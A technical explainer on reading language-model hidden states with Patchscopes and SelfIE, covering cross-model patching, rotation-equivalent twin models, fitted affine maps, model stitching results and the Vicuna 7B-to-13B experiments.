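# Reading one language model's hidden states with another: cross-model patching in Patchscopes and SelfIE

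## How a model is made to describe a hidden state, and two explanations of why it works

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, are methods for putting the internal state of a language model into words. A researcher copies a vector out of a model while it processes one text, pastes the vector into a second run on a different text, and lets the model continue writing. If the second text amounts to "summarise this message" and the vector takes the place of the message, the model will often describe what the vector encodes. Normally one model does both runs, but one model can also supply the vector while another writes the description. This is called cross-model patching, and it is a way to find out why the method works.

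### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, as in the equations that Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, give for layer $\ell$:

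$$\hat{h}^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{h}^{\ell}) + \hat{h}^{\ell}$$

MSA is the attention block and $h^{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The running sum is called the *residual stream*, and its value for one token after one layer is a *hidden state* (many papers call it an "activation"). After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix and gets a probability for every possible next token.

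After a few layers, a hidden state can hold much more information than the token it started from. Researchers had tools for examining hidden states before 2024, including probes and the logit lens. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one property of a hidden state, such as which country it refers to, but it needs labelled examples and a fixed list of answers. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to a state from an earlier layer, but it gives only the single most likely word and works badly in the early layers. A description in free text would be more flexible than either.

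### One Patchscopes run

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents the more general of the two methods. A blog post of the same name (Caciularu and Ghandeharioun, 2024) uses an example in which the text begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", and the aim is to find out how the model interprets "It".

1. The *source model* processes this text, the source prompt. The researcher picks a token and a layer, here "It" at layer 4, and copies the hidden state.
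2. A function, the *map*, may transform the copy. When one model does both runs, the map is usually the identity, which changes nothing.
3. The *reader model* starts on a second text, the *inspection prompt*: "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". It computes as far as a chosen layer.
4. At that layer the copy overwrites the hidden state of the placeholder "?", and the reader model continues from there.

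The inspection prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so a model that follows the pattern will repeat whatever replaces "?". In the example the model writes "Patchscopes", so after four layers the state above "It" already represents the subject of the previous sentence.

In the paper's notation the source state depends on four things, $(S, i, \mathcal{M}, \ell)$: the source prompt, the token's position, the source model and the layer. Five more, the quintuplet $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$, define the reading: the inspection prompt $T$, the placeholder's position $i^*$, the map $f$, the reader model $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the layer $\ell^*$ at which the state goes in. The whole intervention is one assignment, $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$. Two models may have hidden states of different lengths, and then the identity is not even available and some map has to bridge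 the difference. (Ghandeharioun and colleagues call $\mathcal{M}^*$ the "target model". Several later papers use "target model" for $\mathcal{M}$, the model under inspection, which is why "source" and "reader" are safer.)

Changing the inspection prompt changes the output. Replacing x in "The largest city in x" with the hidden state for "States" from "United States" should yield New York City. If the prompt instead lists names with one-line descriptions and ends with x alone, the model describes the entity that the state encodes. The logit lens is also a special case of this method, in which the mapping is the identity and the state is inserted at the last layer.

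This works well on some tasks. With GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Ghandeharioun and colleagues recovered a country's currency from the country's hidden state 51% of the time, against 18% for a trained probe. But the scoring favours the Patchscope, because its answer counts as correct if the right word appears within 20 tokens for at least one choice of insertion layer, while the probe makes only one prediction.

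The procedure has two weaknesses. First, the reader model still has layers to run after the insertion, and those layers can add information that the hidden state never contained. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concede that a successful reading shows only that the information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation", not that it was already there. Second, the placeholder can contaminate the reading. When the state is inserted at a late layer, earlier layers have already processed the original "x", and later tokens can still attend to the results. With Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, the state for "Paris Hilton" yielded pasta, then the hotel chain, then the socialite over layers 1 to 6. From layer 7 on, the model mostly explained that x is a placeholder.

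### SelfIE, and the length of the inserted vector

Chen and colleagues, working at the same time, used chat models' ability to repeat or summarise a passage on request. Their inspection prompt has placeholders in place of the passage. By default, the user's message is one placeholder repeated five times, and the model completes a reply that already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At every generation step, the hidden state under study replaces the hidden states of all five placeholders at layer 3. Other early layers also work, and in a test on their main model, inserting the state at any layer before 20 generally gave higher accuracy than inserting it later. This is perhaps because a late insertion leaves too few layers for the information to travel from the placeholders to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word.

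SelfIE inserts a state from a late layer into layer 3 without applying a map to it. Chen and colleagues justify this by hypothesising that the layers share a "unified representation", since they all add to the same sum in the residual stream. So even within one model, the method assumes that the layers share a coordinate system.

SelfIE uses no second model. It always returns a hidden state to "the same LLM" that produced it. The main experiments use LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, and a smaller comparison adds the 7B and 13B versions. In that comparison, Chen and colleagues asked each model which of two conditions held for an object in a text game, such as whether a door was open or closed. The smaller models scored worse, largely because they more often ignored the instruction to pick one of the two options. The 7B model did so in 27% of its replies and the 13B model in 18%, against 4% for the 70B model.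 When the researchers excluded those replies, the three models scored about the same. A model's score at reading hidden states therefore partly measures how well it follows instructions, and a larger model may score better for that reason alone.

Models also tend to keep writing once they have started. A state that encodes only Mount Everest may produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". To separate the two parts, Chen and colleagues compute a relevancy score for each word $t_i$, the difference that the insertion makes to its probability given the words before it:

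$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the inspection prompt and $h$ is the inserted state. Words that merely follow from "Mount Everest" should score low. But the score cannot distinguish a fact contained in $h$ from one the reader retrieves from its own weights when given $h$, because inserting $h$ raises the word's probability in both cases.

The SelfIE paper has no setting for the length, or *scale*, of the inserted vector, which turned out to matter a good deal in later work. In *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024), Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues applied the method to directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states down into a large set of directions, each ideally standing for one concept. A direction has no length of its own, so the researcher must choose one. The model gave contradictory explanations when the scale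 was too small and empty ones when it was too large, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale differed from one direction to the next, so a model that failed to explain a direction at one scale might well have succeeded at another. Kharlapenko and colleagues ended up generating 32 explanations per direction, at scales from 0 to 200, and looking for ways to pick the good ones automatically. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) similarly runs Patchscopes at several scales and uses a language model to select the scale that gives the most coherent words.

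*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) writes scaling as a simple map, $f(h) = \alpha h$, then trains a series of richer maps while leaving the language model unchanged. Adding one fixed vector gives $f(h) = \alpha h + b$. A full affine map, $f(h) = Wh + b$, can stretch, rotate and shift the state in any way. The results suggest that a model needs help even with its own states. When Llama 3.1 8B interpreted directions from its own residual stream, the error (cross-entropy loss on held-out descriptions) was 4.83 with the identity map and 4.54 with the best single scale. Adding $b$ reduced it to 1.79. Since $b$ is the same for every input, it contains no information about any particular state. It seems to move the state into a region where the model treats it as something to describe.

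A map with enough parameters can memorise answers as well as translate coordinates. The full affine map had an error of 0.64 on the training examples but 1.74 on new ones, and Pepper and colleagues liken what it learned to a lookup table. A success that depends on a large trained map is therefore weaker evidence about the reader than a success with a small one.

A later family of methods trains the reader model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the progression: Patchscopes and SelfIE need no training, LatentQA treats decoding as answering a question about the hidden state, and Activation Oracles extend this to arbitrary questions. Trained readers are more reliable, but their answers could also come from what they learned in training.

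### Two explanations and two rivals

One explanation for why a model can interpret a vector patched in from elsewhere treats a hidden state as a position in a space whose directions have meanings. One direction might stand for "city" and another for "French". The reader's layers have learned to act on those directions, and they do so wherever the vector came from. On this view, reading requires only *shared coordinates*, which means that the same direction must have the same meaning in both models, either directly or after a simple map. A model reading its own states needs little or no mapping. A different reader without a map should fail wherever its directions disagree with the source model's. They can disagree even when the two models behave identically, since one model's states may be a rotated copy of the other's. Models with a common ancestor might agree closely enough to need no map.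 With a good map, any competent reader should do as well as the source model does on itself, and any remaining gap should shrink as the map improves.

The other explanation is *self-specific access*, meaning that a model can read its own states in a way no other model can, even after differences in coordinates, knowledge and input text are removed. As a possible mechanism, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) speculate in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model may put its states into words by reusing the circuits that produced them. If self-specific access is the right explanation, a different model reads the states less well even with a good map between the two models' coordinates.

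Both hypotheses predict that a different model will have trouble reading the source model's hidden states without a map between their representations, so a failure without a map can't decide between them. A test with a map can, but only if the map is simple. A map of unlimited size could contain a copy of the source model's remaining layers and interpret the hidden state itself, in which case no reader model would be at a disadvantage. The claim that a model has special access to its own states can therefore be tested only relative to some limit on the map.

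The literature tends to conflate the two hypotheses. Belinda Li and colleagues propose a "Privileged Access Hypothesis", according to which models trained to explain their own internals do it better than other models given the same training. That is a claim about the *same-model advantage*, the measured gap between self-reading and reading by another model, and not about its cause. They later suggest quantifying the hypothesis through similarity, so that the closer a reader's hidden states are to the source model's, the better it should explain them. Since the source model is closest to itself, privileged access in this sense is the same thing as shared coordinates.

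*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses "privileged" in a different sense, to describe information that someone can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper sets out two ways in which a reading may contain no such information. Under *knowledge overlap*, the hidden state only has to identify the subject, say the United States, and the reader supplies "dollar" from what it learned in training. The reader should then succeed on facts it has learned and fail, or answer with its own version, on facts that only the source model has learned. Under *text inversion*, the reader recovers the input text from the hidden state and answers from that, so it should do no better than a model that is given the text. Both can easily happen together, with the reader recovering the question from the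 hidden state and answering it from what it learned in training.

### What a model reading itself cannot settle

When the same model does both runs, the coordinates match, the reader has any special access a model may have to its own states, it has all the source model's knowledge, and it can recover the text if anything can. All four explanations therefore predict success. The choice of test items can make them even harder to tell apart. In the GPT-J experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that the model could complete from an ordinary prompt, so the reader's own knowledge already included every answer.

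Millicent Li and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took six kinds of question from the earlier Patchscopes and LatentQA tests, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and gave the model the input text and the question but no hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B got 64% right on average. When it read its own hidden states instead, it got 64% after LatentQA training and 38% with Patchscopes. Ministral 8B got 68% from text alone, 61% after LatentQA training and 27% with Patchscopes. The trained Llama reader beat the text-only model by 7 and 8 points on the two kinds of question about athletes, but it had training that the text-only model lacked.

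They also tested text inversion. A separate model learned to reconstruct passages from Llama's hidden states, and Llama then answered from the reconstruction alone. With the states of all the input tokens, Llama got 82% on currencies, against 79% for the trained reader. Results were more mixed with a single token's state, which is all that Patchscopes uses. Reconstruction beat Patchscopes on currencies (44% to 31%) but lost on athletes' sports (49% to 73%) and on the constellations of stars (5% to 28%). Either those states hold something beyond recoverable text, or the reconstruction model was not good enough to recover the text. With Llama as both source and reader, the scores do not show which.

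## A model with rotated coordinates: why an unmapped state can fail and what a map restores

Two language models can give identical outputs on every prompt and still fail to read each other's hidden states. Simple algebra can convert any transformer into a second model that gives the same outputs but represents its hidden states in different coordinates. Because the two models differ in nothing else, comparing them isolates the effect of mismatched coordinates.

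### Building the twin

Pick a rotation $R$ of the residual stream, meaning a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths. Its transpose $R^\top$ turns them back. In the twin, every matrix that adds something to the residual stream gets an extra $R$ on the way out, and every matrix that takes its input from the stream gets an $R^\top$ on the way in:

$$\tilde{E} = RE, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{out}} = R\,W_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}R^\top, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{head}} = W_{\text{head}}R^\top$$

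Here $E$ holds the token vectors at the bottom of the model, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output matrices of an attention or MLP block, and $W_{\text{head}}$ turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. (Any constant that a block adds to the stream needs rotating as well.)

If the original model starts with the vector $h$ for a token, the twin starts with $Rh$. The twin's first block computes $W_{\text{in}}R^\top Rh = W_{\text{in}}h$, the same numbers as in the original, so its attention patterns and neuron activations are also the same. The twin then applies $RW_{\text{out}}$, which adds a rotated copy of the original block's output to the residual stream. A sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum, so after every layer the twin's hidden state is $R$ times the original's. At the top, $W_{\text{head}}R^\top$ undoes the rotation, so both models assign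 the same probability to every next token.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this result in *SliceGPT* and called it *computational invariance*. They used it to compress models. A well-chosen rotation puts the least informative coordinates last, and deleting them does little damage.

Normalisation, which rescales a state before a block uses it, needs care. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides the state by its length (up to a constant). Rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. But most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which does not commute with a rotation. A gain of 2 on the first coordinate stretches the original's states along one direction of meaning and the twin's along another. Folding the gains $g$ into the next matrix before rotating anything, by replacing $W_{\text{in}}$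 with $W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$, makes the equivalence exact apart from rounding error. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at 4-bit precision, uses the same trick. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, and Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the matrices that come before it.

This freedom covers only rotations and reflections. A map that stretches some directions more than others changes the lengths RMSNorm divides by, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that such a map does not generally commute with normalisation.

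So a model's outputs don't determine its axes. Two training runs that start from different random weights have no obvious reason to arrive at the same axes, but a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's axes.

### The same state in two sets of axes

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. In the original model the first stands for "city" and the second for "person", and the token "Paris" has the hidden state $(3, 1)$, which is mostly city with a little person. Rotate the twin by 90 degrees:

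$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The twin stores "Paris" as $(-1, 3)$. The second number represents "city", and the first represents "person" with the sign reversed. A neuron that detects cities has input weights $(1, 0)$ in the original and $(0, 1)$ in the twin, and it gives 3 for "Paris" in both models.

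If a researcher copies $(3, 1)$ from the original into the twin without a map, the twin's city neuron gives 1 and its person neuron gives $-3$. Its later layers then process the state as "slightly a city, and very much not a person", although the twin contains the same information about Paris as the original. Multiplying the state by $R$ first turns it into $(-1, 3)$. The twin's neurons then give city 3 and person 1, and it continues exactly as the original would from $(3, 1)$.

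The unmapped case is worse at realistic hidden-state sizes. After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a state and its rotated copy is typically around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so the raw state would be much like a random vector in the twin's coordinates.

The twin contains a copy of every circuit in the original, including any that might give the original special access to itself, and those copies work perfectly on rotated states. Without a map, the original still describes its own states well, while the twin cannot describe them at all. **A failure without a map is therefore no evidence of self-specific access.** Only a same-model advantage that remains when a good map is used could be evidence of such access.

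The map must be good, because an advantage that remains with a bad map may only reflect the map's errors. A cross-model experiment therefore needs a measure of the map's quality that is independent of the reading task.

Belinda Li and colleagues speculate that models describe their states by reusing the circuits that produced them. If so, the twin would still succeed with a map, since it has the same circuits in rotated form, but a real second model has different circuits and might fail even with a perfect map. The twin therefore shows that failure without a map doesn't establish self-specific access, but it can't rule out such access.

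### Fitting a map between real models

For two real models nobody knows $R$ in advance, and there may be no exact one. The usual approach is to run both models on the same text and record pairs of hidden states, $x_i$ from the source model and $y_i$ from the reader model. A least-squares affine map is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert Wx_i + b - y_i \rVert^2$$

In the two-dimensional example, two pairs are enough to determine a purely linear map. If $(0, 2)$ in the original corresponds to $(-2, 0)$ in the twin, the second column of $W$ must be $(-1, 0)$. Given that column, the pair $(3, 1) \rightarrow (-1, 3)$ means the first column must be $(0, 1)$, so $W = R$. An affine map between two models with 4,096-dimensional states has about 16.8 million parameters. Determining them takes at least 4,097 pairs, and in practice many more.

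An orthogonal map adds the constraint $W^\top W = I$, so $W$ can rotate or reflect but not stretch. The best one has the closed form $W = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, computed after subtracting the means. This map has about half as many free parameters as the unconstrained one and can learn much less beyond a change of axes. It is exactly right for the twin but probably too strict for real models, where the same feature may be strong in one model and weak in the other.

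Where $x_i$ predicts $y_i$ poorly, an affine map fitted by least squares pulls its outputs towards the average $y_i$, so mapped states vary less than the reader's own states. Readers are sensitive to the length of an inserted vector, so a mapped state may need rescaling before we can conclude that the reader cannot interpret it.

Real models also differ in ways the twin does not. Their hidden states may have different widths. A linear map from a narrow model to a wide one can reach only a subspace of the wide model's space, and a map in the other direction loses dimensions. One model may also compute in layer 10 what another computes in layer 20. If their tokenizers split text differently, a token in the source model may have no counterpart in the reader. Researchers can use only models that share a tokenizer, or pair only positions at which both models have processed the same text, such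 as the end of a prompt.

A more powerful map would fit the pairs better, but a large enough one could work out the answer itself instead of only translating the hidden state. If a researcher trains the map by rewarding correct answers about currencies, it could learn to recognise the country and output whatever vector makes the reader write "euro". The same concern applies to the trained adapters that some later methods use.

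A map trained to match the reader's states, rather than to produce correct answers, is less likely to add information missing from the source state, but it still can. The reader's own state for "France" may already include the euro by the chosen layer. A map that learns to reproduce such states will supply the euro even if the source state contained only France. Even an affine map can do this for any country that appears often enough in its training pairs. Keeping the map small and fitting it on text that does not mention the test subjects both help. The source model should also get a trained map of the same kind when it reads itself. Otherwise the comparison may favour the other model, since Pepper and colleagues found that even self-reading improves greatly when the map adds one fixed vector.

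### Controls for a fitted map

One control is a map fitted on shuffled pairs, where each source state is matched with the reader's state for an unrelated text. The source state then carries no information about its partner, so with enough data least squares gives $W \approx 0$ and $b \approx \bar{y}$, the reader's average state. Inserting that average keeps the patched state within the reader's usual range but provides no information about the particular example. Any correct answers therefore come from the inspection prompt and the reader's default tendencies. A map fitted on correct pairs has to do clearly better than this control to show that it transfers information about the example.

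An orthogonal map fitted on shuffled pairs behaves differently because it cannot shrink its output to the average. It is a more or less arbitrary rotation, so the reader receives a vector with the right length but the wrong direction. Running both versions separates the benefit of a plausible average from the benefit of a plausible length.

A researcher can also shuffle at test time by keeping the correctly fitted map, inserting the mapped state of a different example, and scoring the output against the original answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in the model Kimi K2, applies this control to lists of tokens decoded from the model. On one task, a judge model inferred the right answer 92.4% of the time from the correct example's tokens and 0.6% of the time from another example's. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) uses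 the same control for sentences decoded from brain recordings, where a language model could produce a plausible sentence using little information from the brain. The shuffled baseline would be higher in a test on currencies than in either of these cases, because many countries share the euro.

None of these controls measures how good the map is, but a researcher can measure this by inserting mapped states while the second model processes ordinary text and checking how well that model still predicts the next token.

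### Model stitching

That check is older than language-model interpretability. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image-recognition network to the later layers of another through a learned transformation. In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak revived the method under the name *model stitching*. The reasoning is that if a simple transformation is enough for the combined network to work, the two networks must encode information in similar ways. Cross-model patching resembles stitching, but it usually replaces the state of a placeholder in an unrelated prompt, while stitching replaces the states of a whole input and the second network continues the same task.

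Ghandeharioun and colleagues used affine maps to let Vicuna 13B read Vicuna 7B's hidden states. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, later used affine maps to stitch three pairs of language models of different sizes: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models in each pair came from the same family and shared a tokenizer. For a fixed layer in the smaller model, they chose the layer of the larger model whose states correlated most strongly with that layer's states after a linear transformation. For example, they matched layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium.

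The team trained two maps together, one from the smaller model to the larger and one in the other direction, on hidden states from 180,000 samples of web text of up to 512 tokens each (128 for Gemma). The objective was to match the other model's hidden states, with a penalty when mapping a state there and back did not return the original. It did not include next-token prediction, so the losses below (lower is better) are a fair test of what the maps transmit.

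| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M / 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small / medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B / 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The maps transmit a great deal of information. Once mapped, GPT-2 small's states give a loss of 3.08 in GPT-2 medium's upper layers, compared with 3.07 in GPT-2 small's own upper layers and about 10.8 for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. This is strong evidence that the two models' coordinates agree up to an affine map.

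Going from Gemma 2B into 9B raises the 9B model's loss from 2.36 to 3.28, which is about the difference between choosing among 11 equally likely tokens and choosing among 27. Alan Chen and colleagues describe the stitched losses in general as close to those of the unmodified models, which seems generous for Gemma. In all six cases, the stitched model does at least slightly worse than the weaker of the two models alone. A real pair therefore only approximates the twin, and a reader that receives mapped states will probably lose some accuracy because of the map, even if no model has special access to itself.

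Mapping a state from the smaller model to the larger and back raised the loss by less than 1%. This doesn't show that the larger model can use the mapped state, because a 512-number state can be copied into a 768-number space and recovered perfectly either way. The opposite round trip is more informative because the larger model's state has to fit into the smaller model's space. It raised the loss by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma.

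### Which features survive the map

Average loss hides large differences between features, and a reading experiment is usually about particular features. Alan Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of feature. A probe trained on Pythia 70M and applied to states mapped down from the 160M model did about as well, on average over eight classification datasets, as a probe trained directly on the 160M model. Sparse autoencoders transferred less well. The original autoencoders left between 11% and 21% of the variance in the smaller models' states unexplained, while the transferred ones left between 39% and 52% unexplained in the larger models' states. The transferred autoencoders were still a useful starting point for further training, and for Pythia they cut the computation needed to train a good autoencoder on the larger model by about 30 to 50%.

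The most useful result for interpreting failed readings comes from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers use to push a model's output towards some behaviour, in this case replying in another language. With a German vector mapped from Gemma 2B to 9B, the 9B model replied in German 83% of the time, against 85% with a vector computed from its own states. The mapped vectors did much worse than the 9B model's own in Swedish (31% against 79%), Greek (4% against 87%) and Czech (0% against 55%). In French the mapped vector did better, at 69% against 9%.

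Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text the team used to fit the maps, so Greek probably failed because that text contained too little of it. The 9B model has a usable Greek direction, since its own Greek vector works. A reading experiment could fail in the same way. If the map handled common subjects but lost rare ones, the reader model would seem unable to interpret the source model's states about rare subjects, even if the map was at fault.

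Prompt format seems to matter too. Steering transferred less well between the chat-tuned Gemma models when the task was to follow formatting instructions. The team suspects this is because it left out the special tokens that mark chat turns when fitting the maps. This is relevant to cross-model reading because many inspection prompts are chat messages.

In GPT-2, the team also separated structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, from semantic ones, such as one that responds to food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. The loss could therefore be close to normal even when the concept a researcher wants the reader to name has disappeared.

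### Maps that combine several layers

Each of these maps connects one layer to one layer within a model family. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) tests both restrictions on seven instruction-tuned models from three families: Llama (3.2 1B, 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B) and Gemma 2 (2B). Mapping each model to every other gives 42 ordered pairs.

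Their method, MATCHA, takes the source model's states from all layers at once and predicts the second model's states at all layers. First it builds a table of weights with one row for each layer of the second model and one column for each source layer. If $X$ is the stack of source states, the table is

$$\alpha(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(XW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q$ holds a learned vector for each layer of the second model and $W^K$ is a learned matrix. Each row adds up to 1 and mixes the source layers into a single state. The table depends on the input, so different prompts can get different mixtures. One projection, shared by all layers, then carries the mixed states into the second model's space, and a small nonlinear network adjusts the result.

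The researchers trained the maps on the prompts in LIMA, a collection of 1,030 training conversations and 300 test prompts. They used only the hidden state of each prompt's final token, which avoids the tokenizer problem because both models have processed the whole prompt by then. They therefore did not test the maps on tokens in the middle of a sentence, where Patchscopes usually takes its states.

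The main score, Recall@1, is the fraction of test prompts for which the mapped state is closer to the second model's true state for the same prompt than to its state for any other test prompt. Chance is about 1 in 300. The main comparison was with a version of the method that differed only in pairing layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of one model with the middle of the other.

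| Layers in source model | Recall@1, relative depth | Recall@1, MATCHA | Token overlap, relative depth | Token overlap, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.447 | 0.455 |
| More than the second model | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.411 | 0.422 |
| Fewer than the second model | 0.686 | 0.808 | 0.435 | 0.449 |

(The paper labels these groups by size, but its full list sorts them by number of layers. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so that mapping counts as "bigger to smaller".)

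These high scores across families suggest that separately trained models share much more than the twin argument guarantees. The advantage over pairing layers by relative depth was largest between families, where a fixed pairing is least plausible, and pairs involving Gemma did worse than other pairs. But picking the right prompt out of 300 varied ones may require little more than information about its topic, so a mapped state could pass this test and still lack the details a reader would need for a useful description.

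Token overlap is the only retrieval score that depends on the second model's own output matrix. Mixing layers improves it by only 0.008 to 0.014. This score may be more relevant than the others for a reader model, which has to turn the state into words.

Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layers correspond many-to-many, with each layer of one model drawing on a band of neighbouring layers in the other. As evidence, they kept only the strongest source layer in each row of the table, and performance dropped substantially. That test seems unfair to single layers, because the projection had learned to work with mixtures. The comparison with matching layers by relative depth is better, since the researchers trained that version from scratch, although the best single layer may not be at the same relative depth. Versions with one fixed table for all prompts also did worse, which suggests the correspondence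 depends partly on the input.

More capacity alone did not help. A plain two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units, applied to all the source layers at once, did considerably worse than the structured maps. With only about a thousand prompts, it probably memorised its training pairs. Command-V, an earlier method that fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, may also have had too little data. Its Recall@1 was between 0.54 and 0.63, and even the narrowest of the seven models has states of 1,536 numbers, which is more than the number of prompts used for fitting. These low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a linear map could work with enough text.

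The team also trained a linear probe to detect when a model's answers to trivia questions were wrong, then applied it to states mapped in from another model. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.69 with MATCHA and between 0.65 and 0.66 with relative depth. Whether a model is about to make a mistake is a fact about the model, not the text, so this test is closer to self-knowledge than anything else in the study. But MATCHA learns to predict the state that the second model would have had on the same prompt, and some of the transferred signal may only reflect that the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

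## Vicuna 7B read by Vicuna 13B: the first cross-model Patchscopes

Stitching experiments show that an affine map can carry one model's states into another well enough for the second model to keep predicting text, but not that the second model can put those states into words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this in the original Patchscopes paper by having a larger model read a smaller one's states.

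Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried cross-model patching because a small model may not write well enough to describe its own hidden states, and a more capable model might describe the same state more fully. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had already used one language model to explain the neurons of another, but the explaining model received only text and a record of how strongly the neuron responded to each word. A cross-model Patchscope gives the second model the hidden state itself. It was not obvious that this would work, since the two models may differ in architecture and training. In their conference slides, Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore ask first whether cross-model reading is possible, and then whether it makes descriptions more expressive.

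The first cross-model Patchscopes used two pairs of models. In one, Vicuna 7B (32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers) was the source and Vicuna 13B (40 layers, 5,120 numbers) was the reader. In the other, Pythia 6.9B (32 layers, 4,096 numbers) was the source and Pythia 12B (36 layers, 5,120 numbers) was the reader.

Meta trained the LLaMA models behind the two Vicunas separately, and the Pythia models also come from separate training runs, so neither reader is a fine-tuned copy of its source. The models in each pair share a tokenizer and much of their training text, but their hidden states did not inherit a common set of axes. The hidden states also differ in width, which rules out the identity map, so every cross-model reading here depends on a fitted map.

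### Predicting the smaller model's next word

In the first experiment, the source model processes a passage cut off at a random point, taken from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. The researchers copy a hidden state from the last token, apply an affine map, and insert the result at the end of an inspection prompt made of repeated random tokens, like the "cat->cat" prompt. The reader model then predicts one token. The prediction is correct if it matches the token the source model ranked highest after the original passage, even if the passage continued differently in the Pile.

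*Precision@1* is the fraction of passages on which the reader's top token matches the source model's top token. It treats every miss alike. *Surprisal* shows how bad a miss is. If $\tilde{t}$ is the reader's top token and $p$ is the source model's own distribution over next tokens, the surprisal is

$$-\log p(\tilde{t})$$

Suppose Vicuna 7B gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "France" 0.1. The answer "Paris" then has a surprisal of 0.22 (using natural logarithms), "France" has 2.3, and a word to which Vicuna 7B gave a one-in-a-million probability has 13.8. Even a perfect reader has an average surprisal above zero, because the source model rarely gives any word a probability of 1.

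The researchers fitted affine maps between the layers of the two models. Their next-token experiments used 10,000 passages for fitting and 2,000 for testing. A map from 4,096 to 5,120 dimensions has about 21 million parameters, or 4,097 for each output coordinate. If each passage supplied one pair of states, as the description of the method suggests, each coordinate's regression had about 2.4 examples per parameter. With so little data, a regression fits a good deal of noise and is less accurate on new passages, so the results probably understate what an affine map can transmit.

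Even so, Precision@1 reached about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. These are the best values over many combinations of source and reader layers. With 2,000 test passages, the standard error of a single value is about 0.01, so choosing the best of a thousand or so combinations should inflate the result by a few hundredths at most. If the map transmitted nothing about the passage, the reader would give the same answer nearly every time, and no single token is the right answer for 70% of passages. So Vicuna 13B must have received a lot of information about each passage through Vicuna 7B's hidden state.

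It is less clear what kind of information the state carries. It may contain Vicuna 7B's finished prediction, which Vicuna 13B repeats, or enough of the context for Vicuna 13B to make its own prediction. Two models with such similar training will usually predict the same word, so the two possibilities lead to different outputs only where the models disagree, and averaging over ordinary passages hides those cases. Suppose that, after "The capital of Australia is", Vicuna 7B would predict Sydney and Vicuna 13B would predict Canberra. If Vicuna 13B answers Sydney when given the state, it has read Vicuna 7B's prediction, and if it answers Canberra, it has made its own.

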